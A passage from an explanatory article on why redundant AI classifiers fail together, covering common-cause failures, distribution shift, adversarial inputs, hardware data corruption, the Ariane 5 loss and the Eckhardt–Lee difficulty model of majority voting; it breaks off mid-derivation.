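# How adversarial and shifted inputs make AI models fail together

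## What it means for AI models to fail together

A joint failure occurs when two or more AI models in a system fail on the same input, whether they give the same wrong answer or different ones. Engineers use several models in the hope that one will be right where another is wrong, and models that fail jointly do not provide that benefit. How often joint failures occur depends partly on the models and partly on the inputs they receive.

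Suppose a car uses three image classifiers, programs that each label the same photograph of a road sign, and acts on any label that at least two of them agree on. Each classifier is wrong on 1% of signs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one sign in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If they are wrong on exactly the same signs, all three are wrong together on one sign in a hundred, and the car would do just as well with a single classifier. Each classifier is 99% accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone is not enough to determine which case is safer.

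The car has redundancy, meaning that it has more parts than it needs so that it can keep working when one fails. It combines the three classifiers' outputs into one by majority voting. The figure of one in a million assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent. Two failures A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), which means that learning that one classifier has erred leaves the chance that another has erred at 1%. When the errors coincide completely, that chance rises to 100%. Dependence can also help. If no two classifiers ever erred on the same sign, two correct labels would outvote every wrong one.

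Real systems can fall anywhere between these cases. The middle row of the table shows the case where a tenth of each classifier's errors are on signs that all three get wrong, and the rest occur independently.

| How the errors fall | All three err | At least two err |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| A tenth on shared signs, the rest independently | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 800 |
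| All on the same signs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A modest overlap is enough to make a failure of all three a thousand times more likely. Adding more classifiers would not help much if they also failed on the shared signs. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states the general rule for engineered systems: redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a failure that all the parts share.

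The last column needs a qualification, because the result also depends on whether the classifiers that err choose the same wrong label. If two classifiers label a stop sign "speed limit 45", the vote is wrong and the outputs give no clear warning. If one outputs "speed limit 45" and the other "give way", the car has three different labels and no majority. It still lacks the right answer, but it can detect the disagreement and slow down.

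Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, follow the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie in distinguishing faults from failures. A failure is a situation in which a system no longer performs its intended function, and a fault is the supposed cause. They also warn that "error" has a second meaning in machine learning theory, where it can mean a distance between two mathematical functions, such as the one that training found and the best one that the training data allowed. In the road-sign example, a classifier errs, or fails, when its label is wrong, whether or not anything inside it is broken.

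### Common causes and environmental stress

Reliability engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on redundant lines. The valves have a similar design and manufacture, open and close on the same schedule and sit in the same environment, so the chance that both fail is higher than if they failed independently.

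The edges of the concept are less settled. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, makes the point that the term has no standard definition and "means different things to different people". A stricter working definition comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which maintains a database of such events at American power plants. NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), the manual for the analysts who classify the events, sets four conditions:

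- At least two components have failed or are degraded, or would have failed had anyone called on them.
- The failures come close enough together to put the components' mission in doubt.
- A single shared cause and a coupling mechanism link them.
- The failures lie within the boundary that the analysts have drawn around the components.

Two of these conditions must be adapted to fit AI models. The condition about time is simple to adapt, because models that receive the same input fail at practically the same moment. The condition about boundaries is harder. If a power supply fails and two pumps stop, the NRC does not count a common-cause failure, because risk analysts usually include that dependence explicitly in their model of the plant. Similarly, a camera that sends black frames to all three classifiers is a failure of shared equipment. But if the camera works and delivers a sharp picture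 of a stop sign half covered in snow, all three classifiers may still output the wrong label even though no equipment has failed.

The condition about causes involves both a cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause reached several components. NRC lists quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment as the main classes of coupling factor. Removing a cause makes each component more reliable but doesn't necessarily lower the proportion of its failures that it shares with the others. In the road-sign example, better training might halve every classifier's error rate, to 0.5%, and leave the remaining errors on the same signs.

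A failure can also have several layers of causes. In an NRC example, a pump fails because of high humidity. Humidity is the proximate cause, the condition that an investigator can readily identify. The conditioning event, which made the pump susceptible, was that maintenance staff did not seal its control cabinet properly. The trigger event was a steam leak that filled the room with moisture. The snowy stop sign fits the same scheme. Training the classifiers on photographs with hardly any snow makes them susceptible, possibly years before they fail, and a snowfall triggers the failure.

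NRC sorts the causes of failure into seven categories: inadequate design, construction or manufacture; human error in operation; the external environment; causes internal to the component; the state of another component; and two residual categories for unknown and other causes. The external environment, which engineers also call environmental stress, covers conditions harsher than the component's design specifications allow for, such as fire, smoke, moisture, radiation, electromagnetic interference and abnormal temperatures. It can also include vibration, as when one machine shakes another until it fails. These conditions matter for redundancy because they can affect every redundant part at once, as when a flood or an earthquake acts on all the pumps in a building. NRC therefore also classes the environment as a coupling factor. In one recorded case, a leaking pipe sprayed water on the motors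 of several emergency feedwater pumps, and the operators had to declare the pumps inoperable until someone repaired the motors.

NRC also recognises an internal environment, the medium in which components operate, such as water, oil or gas. This is the closest parallel to AI models. At one plant, three of four service water pumps failed because the seawater they were pumping carried too many abrasive particles. Similarly, all the models in a set process the same stream of inputs, and something in it can make several of them fail at once. The parallel is limited because abrasive particles wear a pump down, whereas a difficult photograph does not change a classifier.

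Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) still use the classification in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, in a version with three environmental codes, for ambient stress, extreme stress and the internal environment. They object to the current practice of counting extreme stress among the failures that analysts model as random and describe with a general rate, because it follows directly from an identifiable event, such as debris in a plant's water intake. They propose modelling the event and then the failures that follow from it. Researchers who study joint failures of AI models can similarly choose between quoting a single rate for the failures and asking which inputs produce them.

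### The mix of inputs

The second approach requires a way to describe the inputs. An input distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs reach a system. (Papers on software reliability also call it the usage distribution or the demand profile.) If x is one possible photograph of a sign, the distribution gives the probability that the next photograph is x. Nobody can list all these probabilities, so people describe the distribution by coarse features, such as the share of photographs taken at night.

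An error rate always refers to some input distribution, even when none is stated. Suppose the three classifiers label every clear sign correctly and every snow-covered sign wrongly, and 1% of signs over the year have snow on them. Each classifier then has an error rate of 1%, and all of the errors are joint. If the share of snow-covered signs rises to 30% in January, each classifier's error rate rises to 30%, and so does the vote's, even though the classifiers have not changed.

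In this example, January brings a distribution shift, a change between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it now receives. The series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a simpler case. A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures will probably manage colour pictures too, but it cannot identify a fish if its training pictures never included one. Both the colour pictures and the fish are shifts, but only the fish makes the classifier fail. Two such classifiers might label the fish "cat" and "dog", which is a joint failure even though they disagree. CSET adds that people cannot always tell by intuition which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model, so a shift that looks trivial to a person may still cause errors.

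An input distribution is adversarial if a large share of its inputs are ones that many models get wrong. The term describes the effect on the models, and there may be no adversary. An adversarial distribution also differs from a distribution shift. When the season changes from snow to clear weather, the distribution shifts, but the inputs become easier to classify. A system that has faced the same hard mix of inputs since its first day has an adversarial input distribution without any recent shift. Such a distribution can arise in three ways.

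An attacker puts a few small stickers on a stop sign, designed to make a classifier output "speed limit 45" while drivers still see a stop sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Attackers often have no access to the models in a car, so they must design the stickers with a model of their own. The attack transfers if the stickers also work against the car's models.

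**Someone selects hard inputs.** Suppose a test engineer runs a million ordinary photographs of signs through an existing classifier and keeps, unaltered, those that it mislabels but people read easily. Researchers call such pictures natural adversarial examples and usually collect them to make a demanding test. The classifier she used fails on every picture in the collection because she kept only the ones it mislabeled. How a different classifier would do on them is an open question that bears directly on joint failure.

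**The surroundings change.** Snow falls, or low winter sun shines straight into the car's camera. For some weeks, these pictures make up a large part of what the camera records, though no one designed or selected them to defeat a classifier.

Stickers create photographs that had almost no chance of occurring before. Selection groups together photographs that already occurred a few at a time. A change in the surroundings may do either. Snow-covered signs were already part of the yearly mix in the example, whereas no classifier would have received a photograph of a newly introduced type of sign. The effect on the car is much the same in every case, because its classifiers get a larger share of its inputs wrong.

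### Copies and different models

The three classifiers described so far could be three copies of one trained model or three models built separately. Their failures need quite different explanations in the two cases.

Identical copies of a model have the same learned parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Three copies given the same photograph therefore output the same label, right or wrong. If one is wrong, all three are, which is the case shown in the bottom row of the table. Running copies can protect against hardware faults, because two copies can outvote a third whose computer is faulty, but it doesn't help when the input itself is hard.

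Some models include a random element in their outputs, as language models do when they draw each word from a set of likely candidates. Copies of such a model can answer the same question differently, but their answers are independent only in a limited sense, because the input still fixes how likely each answer is. Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 30% of the time and the right answer otherwise. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 22% of the time. On a harder question, where the model gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, the vote is wrong about 97% of the time. Voting removes some of the random variation and makes the answer the model already favors on that input more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

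AI models can have different parameters because they come from different companies, with different designs and training data, or only because their training started from different random numbers. An N-version system, a term from software engineering, runs several separately built models on one task and combines their outputs. These models need not err on the same inputs. If they err together more often than independence would predict, there must be a reason, though it may be hard to see from outside.

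Models may fail together because they share a part. NRC's manual records that pumps in two separate cooling systems, one for high-pressure injection and one for cooling an isolated reactor core, both tripped during tests on two occasions. Both systems contained the same kind of Teflon disc, which was unsuitable for its purpose. Two AI products with different names and makers may likewise use the same underlying model. Models may also share training data. Delseny and colleagues point out that what a machine-learning component does depends essentially on data, whereas ordinary software depends on instructions. Two models with independently written code may therefore still have learned from largely the same photographs. The cause may also be the input itself, since a sign under ten centimetres of snow gives any classifier little information.

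## Why a bad input differs from a random hardware fault

Three classifiers can all mislabel a snow-covered sign even when the computers they run on are working properly. A random hardware fault is a physical fault that occurs at an unpredictable time in a particular device. It can corrupt a calculation and make a classifier mislabel a sign that it would otherwise have read correctly.

### A flipped bit in a neural network

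A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can turn a 0 into a 1. The effect depends first on which bit flips. Many language models calculate in a format called float16, which gives each number one bit for its sign, five for its exponent (its scale) and ten for its digits. If a number in the network is 0.5, flipping its last digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping its top exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

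The effect of a flipped bit also depends on where it occurs. A flip in a stored parameter distorts every later calculation that uses it until someone reloads the model. A flip in an activation, an intermediate result that the network calculates for one input, affects only the processing of that input.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per trial in three language models and recorded how often the models still answered correctly. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without a fault, and 79.4% when a bit flipped in an activation during the first word of the answer. Flips during later words made no difference on this task, because the first word is the answer. Most flips therefore did no visible harm. Flips during the first word lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, whereas the model got 16% of the questions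 wrong without any fault.

A fault is masked when it leaves the output unchanged. Phi passes its numbers through 32 blocks in sequence, so an error in an early block goes through many later calculations, some of which shrink it while others spread it over more numbers. The model then scores each candidate word and, in these trials, chose the one with the highest score. An error too small to change which word comes first has no effect on the output. In the last three or four blocks, few calculations remain to dilute an error, and accuracy was one or two percentage points lower when the flip occurred there. The flipped bit's position within the number mattered far more. Flips in the top exponent bit reduced Phi's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%.

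Real hardware defects often do more than flip one bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. About half of the corrupted values became zero. Among those with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flip, and the exponent bits flipped least often. Trials that flip one random bit may therefore overstate the danger from exponent flips, at least for permanent defects, and they leave out values that a fault sets to zero. Only about 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", so a program that looks for these values would miss nearly all the corruption.

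The damage from a fault during training can outlast the device that caused it. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values at one in every hundred training steps of two small language models. Some faults caused a sharp rise in the training error that faded over the following uncorrupted steps. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model takes into account, hardly showed at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Any damage that remains is part of the finished parameters, so a random fault in one device becomes a systematic weakness in every copy of the model.

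### How often hardware corrupts results

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centres cause it because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The count ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and they treat these figures as lower bounds because their own tests are incomplete. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, and contrasts this with bit flips caused by radiation, which the industry had earlier reduced to about one per million.

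A defective chip is usually right. When Google's engineers checked processors that they knew to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. For specialised AI chips running training jobs it was 916,000. If one chip in a thousand is defective and each errs about once in 1,200 hours, a chip picked at random gives a wrong output in a given hour with a probability of roughly one in a million. (This is only a rough guide, since it treats the median as typical.)

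Such rates matter when thousands of chips work on one model for months. Meta counted six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Ma, Pei and colleagues also ran the same training on healthy machines and on 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The healthy machines all gave identical results. Three of the faulty machines showed no corruption in the first experiment, while the worst corrupted about 3% of the values in one type of calculation. On several machines, the corruption came in bursts separated by long clean stretches.

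### Why copies help in one case only

Suppose three devices run the same model on the same photograph, and each independently has a 10⁻⁶ chance of corrupting its result. There are three pairs, so the chance that at least two devices fail is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Majority voting therefore makes a failure more than 300,000 times less likely than with one device. Even if two devices did fail, their results would probably differ from each other, and the car could detect that it had no majority.

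According to Tung and colleagues, detecting corruption by running everything twice doubles the computation, and correcting it by a vote of three triples it. Other methods need less computation because they repeat less of the work. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes a method that runs a program twice, compares the final results and, if they differ, repeats only the corrupted tasks that affected the result. Huang and colleagues had a language model generate just the first word of its answer twice. This caught 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy and added about 3% to the wait for that word. Duplication detects only faults that occur after the two attempts separate, and most of the faults it missed had occurred earlier, in the stored record of the prompt that both attempts used, so both produced the same wrong word.

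An input that the model misreads causes the same problem more completely, because it affects all three devices from the start. If the model misreads 1% of signs, a single device is wrong on about 1.0001% of them once hardware faults are included, and three devices that vote are still wrong on 1%.

| | Random hardware fault | Input that the model misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A physical event or defect in one device | A weakness in the trained model, which the input exposes |
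| Repeatability | A passing fault rarely recurs; a defective chip errs again, but not on every run | The same input gives the same error until someone changes the model |
| Effect of a retry | Usually clears a passing fault; a retry on another device also avoids a defective chip | None, unless the model has a random element |
| Effect of identical copies | Two sound copies outvote the faulty one | All copies give the same wrong output |
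| Dependence on the input distribution | Weak for passing faults, stronger for defects that show only with certain data | Strong: a different mix of inputs means a different error rate |
| What an attacker can choose | Usually nothing | The input, and with it perhaps the time and kind of failure |

The hardware side of the last row has an exception called Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker normally has to run code on the same machine, whereas anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

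It can be hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart afterwards. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) reports that hardware faults in language model training frequently look exactly like software anomalies. One test, based on the table, is to run the same input on another device and see whether the error persists. But a defective chip may pass when retested, because its voltage, temperature and internal state vary from run to run. Google sent a selection of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and the makers could not reproduce any problem in 36% of cases.

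### When hardware faults are not independent

The figure of 3 × 10⁻¹² assumes that the three devices fail independently. If they share a room, a cooling failure can overheat all of them and a power cut can stop them all. A burst of radiation can upset several chips at once. Devices that exchange results can also pass errors to one another. Meta describes how a single "not a number" value from one accelerator can spread through the calculations of an entire training cluster and halt it.

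Reliability engineers often describe such dependence with the beta-factor model. It divides each device's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from shared causes that disable all the devices together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect each device independently. For three devices,

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the shared part is 10⁻⁴ and the independent part is (9 × 10⁻⁴)³, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If all failures were independent, the total would be 10⁻⁹, so the shared failures make complete failure about 100,000 times more likely. Adding a third device barely reduces the probability of complete failure, from 1.008 × 10⁻⁴ with two devices to 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ with three. A β of 0.1 is realistic for engineered systems, since Jones puts common causes at typically a tenth of all failures.

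The road-sign example, in which a tenth of each classifier's errors fell on shared signs, was a beta-factor model with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. For identical copies that misread an input, β is 1. For different models it is lower, and it depends on the inputs as well as the models. If the models agree on clear signs and all fail in snow, β is higher in winter than in summer. The beta-factor model also treats a shared cause as all or nothing, whereas a difficult photograph may cause two models to fail but not the third. A more detailed model gives each input x its own probability of failure, θ(x), called the difficulty function.

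### Systematic failures also arrive at random

Engineers call failures of the second kind systematic, because they are built into a design and recur whenever the same conditions recur. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) argues that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, and that probability still applies. A program that fails once on some input will always fail on it until someone repairs the fault, but nobody knows which input will come next. The program's probability of failure is therefore the combined probability of all the inputs that make it fail. In this sense systematic failures are "just as 'random'" as hardware failures, though the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive rather than about the device.

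This is why we can speak of an error rate even for a deterministic classifier. Littlewood and colleagues warn testers that methods for predicting a program's reliability from tests in one environment do not carry over to another.

Some hardware faults also depend on the input. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, describes a defective processor that miscalculated powers of certain numbers. The engineers were able to reproduce the error with a 60-line program. Like a classifier's errors, this fault appeared only on certain inputs, but a second processor of the same type without the defect would have calculated correctly.

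Random sampling makes bad inputs harder to tell apart from hardware faults, since a language model that fails on a bad input may give the right answer on a retry. Huang and colleagues switched sampling off so that any change in the output had to come from the injected fault. Ma and colleagues also fixed the order of the arithmetic, since rounding alone can make two working machines disagree slightly. Ordinary use has neither precaution, so a changed answer on a retry is poor evidence of faulty hardware.

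### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up less than a minute after liftoff on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was a backup for the other. *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions (1996), reconstructs what happened.

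Both units contained software from the older Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 flew a different path and gained horizontal velocity much faster. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number became too large. The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed on the same conversion within a tenth of a second. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles. The rocket veered and broke apart under the aerodynamic load.

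Neither unit was broken, and both measured the velocity correctly. The board traced the loss to the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware failures. If failures are random, it makes sense for a unit to shut down when it detects an error, because the other unit is almost certainly working. In this case, both units shut down. The engineers had also not tested the units with the new rocket's trajectory, so a distribution shift exposed a weakness that had not appeared in years of successful Ariane 4 flights.

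The Boeing 787 had a similar fault, though the trigger was time. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which said that the aircraft's four main generator control units would all shut down together after 248 days of continuous power if they had started at the same moment. Starting the units on different days would have prevented the simultaneous shutdown but left the fault in place. Starting copies of a classifier at different times would not prevent them from failing together on the same photograph.

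Both examples involve conventional software, where the dangerous value is easy to state once found. An engineer could have compared Ariane 5's planned velocities with the limit of 32,767 before the launch. But no one can read from a trained classifier's parameters a comparable boundary around the inputs it gets wrong.

### Where the comparison with stress breaks down

Heat and difficult inputs can both affect every redundant part at once, but heat can also cause lasting damage. It can crack a solder joint, and the crack remains after the temperature falls, so the component is weaker the next time it gets hot. An image of a snowy sign doesn't damage a classifier, even if the classifier processes a thousand of them.

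Engineers can let an overheated part cool, or replace it before or after it wears out. Replacing a classifier with a fresh copy doesn't help, because the copy has the same weakness. The operators have to retrain the classifier, switch to a different model or keep it away from the inputs it misclassifies. Operators can also tell when a part has left its safe range by comparing its temperature with a rated limit, but nobody has an equally dependable way to measure the difficulty of a photograph.

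Some AI systems do change with their inputs, so the harm from a bad input can outlast the input itself. If a model continues to learn while in use, bad examples can change its parameters. A language model uses the earlier part of a conversation when it answers, so a misleading document can distort its later answers until the conversation ends.

Physical stress does not always cause damage, either. Littlewood and colleagues mention hardware design faults that merely make a system very vulnerable to a stressful condition, such as electromagnetic interference. A badly shielded circuit may misbehave near a radio transmitter and work normally again once out of range. Every circuit of that design has the same weakness, and the interference exposes the weakness without making it worse. A classifier that fails in snow is more like this circuit than like a cracked joint.

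### How car safety standards separate the two

ISO 26262, a road vehicle standard covering hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, makes a similar distinction. Its current edition, from 2018, separates random hardware failures, which follow a probability distribution, from systematic failures, which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. For the most safety-critical functions, it sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. It sets no numerical target for systematic failures and relies on disciplined development and testing to prevent them.

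A car can meet all of these requirements and still misread a stop sign. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur without any malfunction, because the specification or performance of a function is not good enough for the situation. The standard calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun in the camera, that turns a functional insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Developers have to search for triggering conditions, including ones nobody has yet identified, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

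In the three-classifier car, a flipped bit in one computer falls under the hardware provisions of ISO 26262. A programming mistake in the voting software is a systematic failure under the same standard. If all three classifiers misread a snow-covered sign, the weakness in the models is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 and the snow is the triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs in AI components.

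Running three copies of one classifier on separate computers would help the manufacturer reach the hardware target but would add nothing to the case under ISO 21448. Engineers can use component failure rates for the hardware target, but to assess triggering conditions they need to know what the car will encounter on the road and how often.

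## How the input distribution sets the chance of joint failure

Some road signs are hard for almost any classifier, so how often several classifiers fail together depends on how often such signs appear. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, gives a formula for this dependence in programs that separate teams develop to one specification. Applying the formula to trained models extends that work by substituting a training run for a programming team.

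Teams that work separately may still find the same problems hard. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an aircraft with computerised controls. A correct response to a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program than a correct response to level flight in perfect conditions, so several teams are likely to make mistakes in the landing case.

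### Difficulty as a probability

A development process could produce many different models, some more likely than others. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a model drawn at random from this population fails on input x. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate it with a population of four programs and five inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
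| Share of all inputs | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| Program 1 (10% of the population) | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Program 2 (20%) | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Program 3 (40%) | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Program 4 (30%) | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Programs 2 and 3 fail on input 3. Together they make up 60% of the population, so θ is 0.6 for that input. Difficulty therefore depends on the development process as well as on the input. If the teams changed their methods and program 4 became more common while the others became less common, input 5 would become harder and inputs 2, 3 and 4 easier.

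Nobody can list all possible road-sign classifiers in this way, but the definition still applies to them. If a laboratory trained a thousand classifiers by the same procedure from different random starting numbers, and 800 of them misread a photograph, the photograph's θ for that procedure would be about 0.8.

### Why independent models fail dependently

Let Q(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let X stand for that unknown next input. A model drawn at random fails on x with probability θ(x). Averaging over the inputs gives its overall error rate:

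P(one fails) = Σ Q(x) θ(x) = E[θ(X)].

Σ stands for a sum over all inputs, and E for an average that weights each input by how often it occurs. Now draw a second model independently of the first, so that knowing which model came first gives no information about the second. For a known input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs again gives

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ(X)²].

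The variance of the difficulty, Var(θ(X)), measures how much θ differs from one input to another. By definition it equals E[θ(X)²] − E[θ(X)]², and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)]² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term is the product of the two error rates, which is the chance of joint failure under independence. The second term, the variance of the difficulty, is the excess over that chance. It is never negative, so two models drawn independently from one population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

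Models can fail independently on every single input and still fail dependently on a random one. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins. Neither coin affects the other, but if the first lands tails, the second condition is probably in force, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

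A classifier's mistake is evidence of the same kind. When one classifier misreads a photograph, the photograph is probably a hard one, and so the next classifier is more likely to misread it too. In symbols,

P(second fails, given that the first fails) = E[θ(X)] + Var(θ(X)) / E[θ(X)].

The two failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which requires θ to have the same value for every input that ever occurs. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. θ varies even if most inputs cause no program to fail and a few cause some programs to fail. They also warn against treating rare joint failures as a sign of independence, because independence depends on whether θ varies, not on whether it is low.

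R. P. Hughes developed a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of theirs, with operating environments in place of inputs. Littlewood explains it with a cooling system that needs at least one of two pumps to start. If the first pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for all pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. Mathematically, stressful conditions reduce the benefit of a second pump in the same way that a difficult photograph reduces the benefit of a second AI model.

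### An example with easy and hard signs

Suppose that every road sign is either easy, with θ = 0.01, or hard, with θ = 0.8, such as a sign under snow. The developers draw their classifiers independently from one population and then leave them unchanged. Only the share of hard signs varies.

| | 1% hard | 50% hard | Only hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 0.0179 | 0.405 | 0.800 |
| Two models both fail | 0.0065 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
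| Two both fail, if failures were independent | 0.00032 | 0.164 | 0.640 |
| At least two of three fail | 0.0093 | 0.448 | 0.896 |
| Correlation between two models' failures | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |

In the first column, one model fails with probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0179. Two models both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0065, about twenty times the probability if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard signs, although only one sign in a hundred is hard. Hard signs also account for 45% of a single model's failures, so when one model fails, the chance that the second fails rises from under 2% to 36%.

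When half of the signs are hard, that chance rises to 79%, so no fixed β in a beta-factor model would suit both summer and winter.

The bottom row needs more careful reading, because a low correlation doesn't mean that joint failure is rare. Correlation is a common measure of how far two models' failures coincide. It is 0 if the failures are independent, 1 if they always occur on the same inputs and negative if the models tend to fail on different ones. For two models from the same population, with an average error rate p = E[θ(X)], it equals Var(θ(X)) divided by p(1 − p). In the example, it rises from 0.35 to 0.65 as hard signs become more common. (It peaks at about 0.71, when roughly a fifth of the signs are hard.) When all of the signs are hard, it falls to zero because θ no longer varies, even though both models then fail on 64% of signs, the highest rate in the table.

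The correlation is also zero if every sign is easy, but both models then fail on only one sign in ten thousand, 6,400 times less often than when every sign is hard. Correlation measures how much one model's failure changes the other's chance of failing. If all the signs are known to be hard, one model's failure gives no new information about the sign, so the other's chance of failing stays at 80%. A low correlation is reassuring only if the individual error rates are also low, and both depend on the input distribution. Quoting the probability of joint failure together with the distribution it refers to avoids this problem.

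### When voting makes matters worse

The fourth row of the table shows that when half the signs are hard, a single model fails on 40.5% of all signs and a majority vote of three models fails on 44.8%, so the car would do better with one classifier than with three.

For a given input, all three models fail with probability θ³, and exactly two fail with probability 3θ²(1 − θ). The chance that a majority fails is the sum, 3θ² − 2θ³. If θ is 0.5, this is also 0.5, and voting changes nothing. Below that threshold voting reduces the failure probability, from 0.01 to 0.0003 on an easy sign. Above it voting increases it, from 0.8 to 0.896 on a hard one. The threshold is the same for any odd number of models, and a larger number pushes the result further towards 0 or 1. (Copies of a language model that samples its answers follow the same rule.)

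Whether voting helps overall depends on how often inputs fall on each side of the threshold. In the example, voting becomes worse than a single model once slightly more than 9% of signs are hard. At that point, a single model is still right on about 92% of all signs. If the models failed independently, voting would clearly improve on this, because an average error rate below 50% would be enough. But an average below 50% does not guarantee an improvement when some signs are harder than others.

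Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is on average at least as good as a single version if, for every range of difficulties below 0.5, inputs in that range are at least as common as inputs in the mirror-image range above 0.5. For instance, the condition requires inputs with θ between 0.2 and 0.3 to be at least as common as those with θ between 0.7 and 0.8. The simplest case is a population in which no input makes more than half of the versions fail. The condition is not necessary, however. The road signs break it even when only 1% are hard, since no signs have a difficulty near 0.2 to balance those at 0.8, but voting still halves the failure rate.

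Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. As their number grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs with θ above 0.5, plus half of any share with θ at exactly 0.5. With 1% hard signs, it approaches 1% from below. A majority fails on 0.926% of signs with three models and on 0.943% with five, so three is the best number here. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number is seven.

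Hard inputs can make voting less effective even when every input lies far below the threshold. Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population in which no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and only a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest ones. A single program fails on average on 2 in 10,000 inputs. If programs failed independently, five would have to vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen. Five programs do reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 under independence. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulties as plausible for real software because nobody had measurements to use instead.

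All these majority figures count a vote as failed whenever more than half of the models are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. For a critical task such as flight control, Eckhardt and Lee conservatively assumed that nothing else could step in if the vote failed. For the car, which can detect a three-way disagreement, 44.8% is an upper limit on how often a shared wrong label wins the vote.

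### Different development methods

So far, all the models have come from one population. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that developers build by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has a difficulty function of its own. If one model comes from method A and the other from method B, they both fail on a given input with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

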